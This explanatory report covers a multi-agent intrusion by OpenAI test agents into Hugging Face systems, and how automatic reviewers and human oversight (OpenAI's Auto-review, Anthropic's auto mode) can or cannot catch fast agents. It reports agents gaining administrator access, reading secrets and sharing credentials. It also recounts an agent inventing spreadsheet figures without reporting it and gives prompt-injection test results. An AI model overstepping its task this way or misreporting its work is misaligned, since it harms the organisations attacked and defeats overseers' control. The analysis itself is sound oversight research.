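The agents ran code on 41 of the worker systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they tampered with the public models or datasets.

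#### How fast were the agents?

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the first from 9 July at 02:28. The security expert Schneier (2026) quotes this count in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Over the four and a half days, the recovered actions averaged one every 22 seconds. A person could enter commands at that rate, but not for that long without sleep. The average hides bursts of activity and leaves out actions that Hugging Face couldn't recover. One action may also do far more than one typed command.

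Having many agents helped the attack in other ways. Hugging Face login details that one agent obtained on 11 July were on the message board 26 minutes later, where any other agent could use them. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk. Agents' findings also stayed on the board after their runs ended, so stopping a single agent wouldn't have stopped the attack.

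The messages came too fast for anyone to follow live. A new message or file appeared about every six seconds on average, and reading them all at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, or 24 working days. Even afterwards, the METR and Redwood researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

METR's investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, and METR says its data miss a small fraction of the agents' activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. Checking OpenAI's own account was outside the investigation's scope.

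#### When did people notice?

The detection delay depends on who was supposed to notice the intrusion. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which was at most about five days after the agents first obtained its data on Saturday 11 July. Its detection system uses a language model to pick out important signals from routine security data.

Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack from its logs, which it says took hours instead of days. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's, so it switched to an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

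OpenAI took longer, receiving its alert 8 days and 7 hours after the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face and nearly six days after the last action that Hugging Face recovered. The alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, when the two companies compared the stolen login details.

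*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, instead says the companies first communicated about the attack on or around 20 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and the one on 5 July led staff to rebuild the compromised service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet understand why the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. As at Knight, people received a warning in time but didn't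 stop the machines.

OpenAI did not begin stopping the test runs until 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took full control of one of OpenAI's machines. One agent completed its assigned hacking challenge at 17:34, three minutes before staff began stopping the runs.

The next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July and shut down another version from the same model family on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

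### Would slower machines have been stopped in time?

| | Knight Capital | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines involved | At first one server, later up to eight | Several copies of Claude | About 700 agents |
| Speed | About 1,500 trades a second | Often several requests a second | One recovered action every 22 seconds |
| Detection delay | Close to zero | Unknown | Up to 5 days at Hugging Face; over 8 days at OpenAI |
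| Time from detection to stopping | About 45 minutes | About ten days of investigation and bans | 5.6 hours to the first stopped runs, after the attack had ended |
| Would a slower machine have done less harm? | Yes | Unclear | Probably, but only if much slower |

Knight's faulty function had no natural end point, so every extra trade per second added to the loss. If the router had run at a hundredth of its speed and staff had still taken 45 minutes to stop it, the loss would have been about $4.6 million at the same average loss per trade. It would probably have been smaller still, because Knight's own trades were moving prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

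Whether the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted too fast for people to respond depends on which company might have stopped them. The agents were active for about 58 hours, from the first theft of data to the last recovered action. OpenAI's alert came 199 hours after that theft, so the agents would have had to be about 3.5 times slower to still be working when it arrived.

Hugging Face could have intervened against slower agents before they gained as much access. The actual agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one system to having administrator access across several clusters of servers. At a tenth of the speed, this would have taken until 17 July, and Hugging Face had removed the agents by then. This assumes it would have noticed slower agents just as soon, although they would have produced fewer suspicious signals per hour.

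A slower attack might also have run out of time. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. If the runs had a fixed time limit, slower agents would have achieved less before reaching it.

Speed made more difference on 19 July, once OpenAI's staff were responding. If the agents had worked at half the speed after the alert, they would have reached the 956 secrets at about 17:23, just before staff began stopping the runs. They would not have taken full control of the machine until about 19:55.

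With a slower model, GTG-1002 would probably have attacked fewer organisations in the same time. But without knowing when the attacks began, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company would then have stopped them before the first successful break-in. The attackers also spent time checking Claude's claims, and a slower model wouldn't necessarily have slowed that work.

A quicker human response could have limited the Hugging Face attack even if the agents had run just as fast. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. If such an alert had gone out when the agents ran their first command that Saturday, a responder would have had more than twelve hours to cut them off before they gained administrator access across several clusters.

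## Supervising agents that act too fast to watch

People who receive an alert such as Hugging Face's new one learn that an agent may already have done something wrong. Checking every action before it takes effect would be safer, but it becomes harder as agents get faster. In the a16z interview of October 2026, according to Z Potentials, OpenAI's James Sun said that users can watch a slow agent, but this limits the tasks it can do, because nobody can sit there all the time. Watching also wastes users' time, he said, since the agent is slower than they are. Once an agent is too fast for people to review everything it does, companies need other ways to control how far people are involved and to trace what the agent did.

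OpenAI uses an automatic reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. Sun called it Guardian and said it checks whether every action is safe and matches the user's written intent. Consumers may prefer never to see an approval request, while a company can decide which kinds of actions to allow.

### How many people would it take?

If an agent performs *a* actions per second and a person needs *c* seconds to check one, keeping up with it takes *a* × *c* people. At 2 actions per second and 5 seconds per check, one agent needs 10 reviewers at a time. Running it around the clock would take 42 reviewers, each working 40 hours a week.

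Even ten reviewers could only check actions after the agent had performed them. If the agent had to wait for approval each time, each action would take 5.5 seconds instead of half a second, so the task would take eleven times as long. Only one action would be waiting at a time, so nine of the ten reviewers would be idle.

The agents that researchers have timed are slower than this. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra at high effort performed an average of 149 actions in about 15 minutes, or one every 6 seconds. A person who needs 5 seconds to check each action could just keep up, and would spend 15 minutes on a task that takes a skilled user about 96 minutes. Watching one such agent can therefore still save time, but the same person couldn't follow two. Astra also sent its actions in batches of about three, so some came faster than the average. A person may be able to check a click in 5 seconds,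 but would need far longer to check a script that changes a thousand files.

### What OpenAI's reviewer checks

OpenAI's documentation confirms that the reviewer exists but describes a narrower job for it than Sun did. The product is called Auto-review, and "guardian" appears in the names of its settings and policy files. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* (May 2026), an agent in Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and which networks it can reach. The agent needs no review for anything the sandbox allows. For anything else, such as changing a file outside the sandbox or opening a new website, it must make a request, which the reviewer approves or denies. After a denial, the agent must find a safer way or ask the user.

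At that time, requests to operate a desktop application still went directly to the user. OpenAI may have expanded the reviewer's role since then. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* says that Auto-review can handle "eligible" browser actions, so it doesn't cover all of them. OpenAI also has a separate system that, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". Sun may have been describing the two systems together.

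Company settings match his account better. Administrators can allow or block individual websites and desktop applications, control uploads and downloads for each site, and turn off automatic review where they want a person to decide. They can also choose whether a website approval lasts for one request or a whole conversation, and whether employees may save a permanent approval. An employee's approval can't override an administrator's block.

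A rule for a website applies equally to reading an invoice there and paying it. To treat them differently, OpenAI offers confirmation policies, which can require a person's approval before consequential actions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reviewer works inside OpenAI. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 interruptions instead of three.

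These figures show that the reviewer rarely obstructs agents' work, but they don't measure how often it misses dangerous actions. Because such actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, the researchers tested the reviewer on synthetic cases. It denied 90.3% of the actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

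The reviewer may also help less as the agent improves. In OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, the reviewer cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended behaviour by four-fifths, but cut Astra's rate, which was already much lower, by only a quarter. The mistakes a more careful model still makes may also be hard for a second model to recognise.

### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, so the company built an automatic reviewer called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer approval rate of 97%. The company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August.

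The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, partly because the user can review the edits later through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Most other actions first go through a fast filter, which gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower check reasons about it before deciding whether to block it.

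On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user had authorised, the second stage raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second stage identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a set of changes hasn't necessarily agreed to erase the history of those changes.

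| | OpenAI's Auto-review | Anthropic's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewer | Anything the sandbox allows | Reading, searching, edits inside the project, and actions the user's rules allow |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, agent's visible messages, actions and their results | User's messages and the agent's actions |
| Misses when the agent goes too far | 9.7% of synthetic cases | 17% of 52 real cases |
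| Blocks in ordinary use | 0.07% of all actions | 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Limit on repeated denials | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |

The miss rates come from different test cases, so they don't show which reviewer is better. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% across 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, far above either company's figure.

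The companies also show their reviewers different information. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving a bad action, and hides the results of earlier actions because they may contain hostile text. As a result, when the agent wants to cancel a job, the reviewer can't tell whether it looked up the job number or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer has more context for such decisions, but also reads more text that could mislead it.

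Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions separately, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. In each scenario, a web page or another outside source contained instructions for the agent to do something harmful. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% without it. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude without auto mode, so most of its protection came from the model itself. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and the test didn't include Astra.

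### When false alarms fill the day

An automatic reviewer saves human work only if it raises few false alarms. Suppose a company's agents perform a million actions a day, about as many as six agents working around the clock at 2 actions per second, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. For *A* actions, a harmful share *h*, a catch rate *c* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

missed actions = *A* × *h* × (1 − *c*)

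alerts = *A* × (*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*)

A reviewer that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones misses 5 of the 100 harmful actions and raises about 10,100 alerts. If a person spends a minute on each alert, checking them all takes 168 hours a day, which is the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Only 95 of the alerts, fewer than one in 100, concern a harmful action.

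A higher catch rate would hardly change the workload, because nearly all the alerts are false. A reviewer that caught every harmful action would still raise about 10,100 alerts. Halving the false-alarm rate would nearly halve that number. The next table also applies Anthropic's measured rates to the same million actions, assuming those rates hold for this mix of work.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions missed | Alerts | Human checking |
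|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 5 | 10,094 | 168 hours |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 5 | 5,095 | 85 hours |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 7 | 85,085 | 1,418 hours |
| Anthropic's two stages together | 17 | 4,083 | 68 hours |

Anthropic's second stage thus saves 1,350 hours of checking but results in ten more harmful actions. That is clearly worthwhile if those actions overwrite drafts, but not if they wipe customer databases.

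Both products avoid most of the remaining work by sending denials back to the agent instead of to a person. In OpenAI's snapshot, three actions in 10,000 ended with a question to the user. At that rate, a million actions would produce 300 questions, or five hours of work. Nobody would routinely look at the other denials, or at the harmful actions the reviewer approved.

### Why people miss dangerous actions

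In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are poorly suited to this kind of supervision. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where machines do the routine work and people have to watch for rare failures. Citing earlier experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People also can't check a computer's decisions in real time when it decides faster and weighs more information than they can, so they can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. And people who rarely do the work by hand lose the skill they need when the machine fails.

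Users who approve 97% of an agent's requests may be careful, since most of the requests are probably harmless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

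Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. About 17% rejected it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, regardless of session length.

People caught only six commands that the automatic reviewer missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Asking a person to confirm everything the reviewer approves would therefore take a lot of time and add very little safety, at least with prompts like these.

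The testers probably did worse than people would at their own jobs, because they had no project or data of their own to lose. Someone responsible for a company's database might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode rejected harmless commands in the experiment, and a reviewer that rejected every command would have caught 100% of the harmful ones.

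Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users may choose manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also exclude unflagged sessions.

If the people checking the 95 correct alerts did as badly as the testers, they would stop only 13 of those actions. They would probably do better, because an alert warns them that something may be wrong. But with more than 100 false alarms for every real one, they might soon get used to dismissing alerts.

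As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic study of Claude Code in which new users fully automated approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. This kind of supervision works only while the user can follow what the agent is doing.

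### What each kind of oversight costs

Most alternatives to checking every action are designed to use human attention only where it matters. The following table compares the time they take for a task of 1,000 actions at 2 actions per second. The checking times are assumptions, but the share of actions sent to the automatic reviewer, 7.2%, comes from OpenAI's snapshot.

| Oversight | Task takes | Person's time |
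|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 min | none |
| Person approves every action, 5 s each | 92 min | 83 min |
| Automatic reviewer checks 72 actions, 2 s each | 10.7 min | none unless it stops |
| Person approves 5 irreversible actions, 30 s each | 10.8 min | 2.5 min |
| Limit of one action per second | 16.7 min | none |
| System saves a copy before starting, 10 s | 8.5 min | none unless something goes wrong |
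| Person checks a random 1% afterwards | 8.3 min | 50 s |
| Person approves the plan first | 11.3 min | 3 min |

The automatic reviewer adds little delay because most actions skip it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that the check may slightly affect delay and cost. The time saved by removing interruptions can exceed this delay. Anthropic says auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests, although the most productive developers may have been the first to switch.

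#### Approval for irreversible actions

Asking a person only before payments, deletions or messages to outsiders keeps the task close to full speed if the person answers quickly. If the person took ten minutes to answer each of the five requests, the task would take 58 minutes instead of 10.8. An agent running overnight might be stuck at the first request until morning.

Reviewers are also likely to pay more attention to each request when there are fewer of them. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in six, so each request also has to make the consequences clear. The developer site Tenten recommends showing the target, the scope and the expected change. "Delete 2,000 customer records" is easier to judge than the line of code that would do it.

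It can be hard to tell in advance which actions are irreversible. Overwriting a file, for example, can do lasting harm only if no copy exists. Auto mode therefore checks for unsaved changes before it allows a command that could discard them. OpenAI leaves part of the decision to users. It advises them to give the agent one clear task at a time and to stay present for tasks that involve payments, passwords or security settings. Users who follow this advice get little benefit from a faster agent on those tasks.

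#### Speed limits

Slowing an agent down gives people more time to notice a mistake, as the incidents with Knight Capital and OpenAI's agents showed. But a speed limit on all actions also slows harmless ones, such as reading and scrolling. Halving the speed in the example doubles the time the agent takes, and even one action per second is five times faster than a person can check if each check takes five seconds.

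Limiting particular actions slows an agent much less than limiting everything it does. Suppose an agent starts sending the wrong email to customers, and someone notices after half an hour. At two emails a second, 3,600 customers would have received it. With a limit of 20 evenly spaced emails an hour, only ten would have received it, and the agent could still read, calculate and write drafts at full speed. A company that needs to send 3,600 emails would have to raise the limit for that task. Limiting the number of emails also doesn't prevent the harm from a single email that contains a secret.

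The limits on repeated denials in both products serve a similar purpose. An agent that keeps asking for actions the reviewer rejects may have misunderstood its task, so stopping it after three denials loses little useful work.

#### Undo

If people can reverse an agent's mistakes, they don't have to prevent all of them. This suits fast agents because making a copy to restore from takes a few seconds, and the agent can then work at full speed. Auto mode lets Claude edit project files without a check because people can reverse those edits.

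Restoring an old copy helps only if someone notices the mistake, and it can also remove good work. At 2 actions per second, going back one hour discards up to 7,200 actions. Frequent copies reduce this loss but take more time and storage. If people or other agents have changed the same files in the meantime, the company may have to separate the good changes from the bad ones by hand. Restoring a copy also can't take back a payment or a document that an outsider has already read. Undo therefore works best together with approval for the actions it can't reverse.

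#### Random samples

Checking a random sample of the agent's work afterwards doesn't slow the agent, and it can reveal mistakes that the automatic reviewer approved. It is good at finding common faults. If 5% of an agent's invoices contain an error, a sample of 100 will include about five faulty invoices.

Checking a random sample of actions is a weak way to find rare harmful ones. If 100 of an agent's million actions are harmful, a 1% sample would contain one of them on average and take 14 hours to check at 5 seconds per action. The chance of the sample containing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the person checking recognises only 13.6% of harmful actions, the chance of finding any falls to 13%. Sampling payments and deletions more heavily than clicks would improve these odds, but the checker would still find harmful actions only after they had taken effect.

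#### Plans and summaries

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read the plans and form opinions about them. It doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans, since users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. A plan also shows how the steps fit together, which a single command often doesn't.

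If a supervisor approves a plan, the agent pauses only once, at the start, however many actions follow. For a task like Astra's, with 149 actions, three minutes spent on the plan would replace more than 12 minutes of checking actions at 5 seconds each. However, the plan only covers what the agent expects. When the approval rules changed partway through the purchasing task in *OSWorld 2.0*, a supervisor who had approved the plan at the start would have had no reason to notice if the agent was still following the old rules. The agent could stop for a new approval whenever its plan changes, but on an unpredictable task this might bring back many of the interruptions.

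A summary at the end is quick to read and doesn't delay the agent, but an agent that writes its own summary may leave things out. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, the agent that filled a spreadsheet with invented figures never mentioned doing so. Ordinary software can instead use the record of the agent's actions to list the files changed, messages sent and money spent. Such a list would show that the spreadsheet had changed, but the supervisor would still have to compare the figures with the original bills to discover that they were invented.
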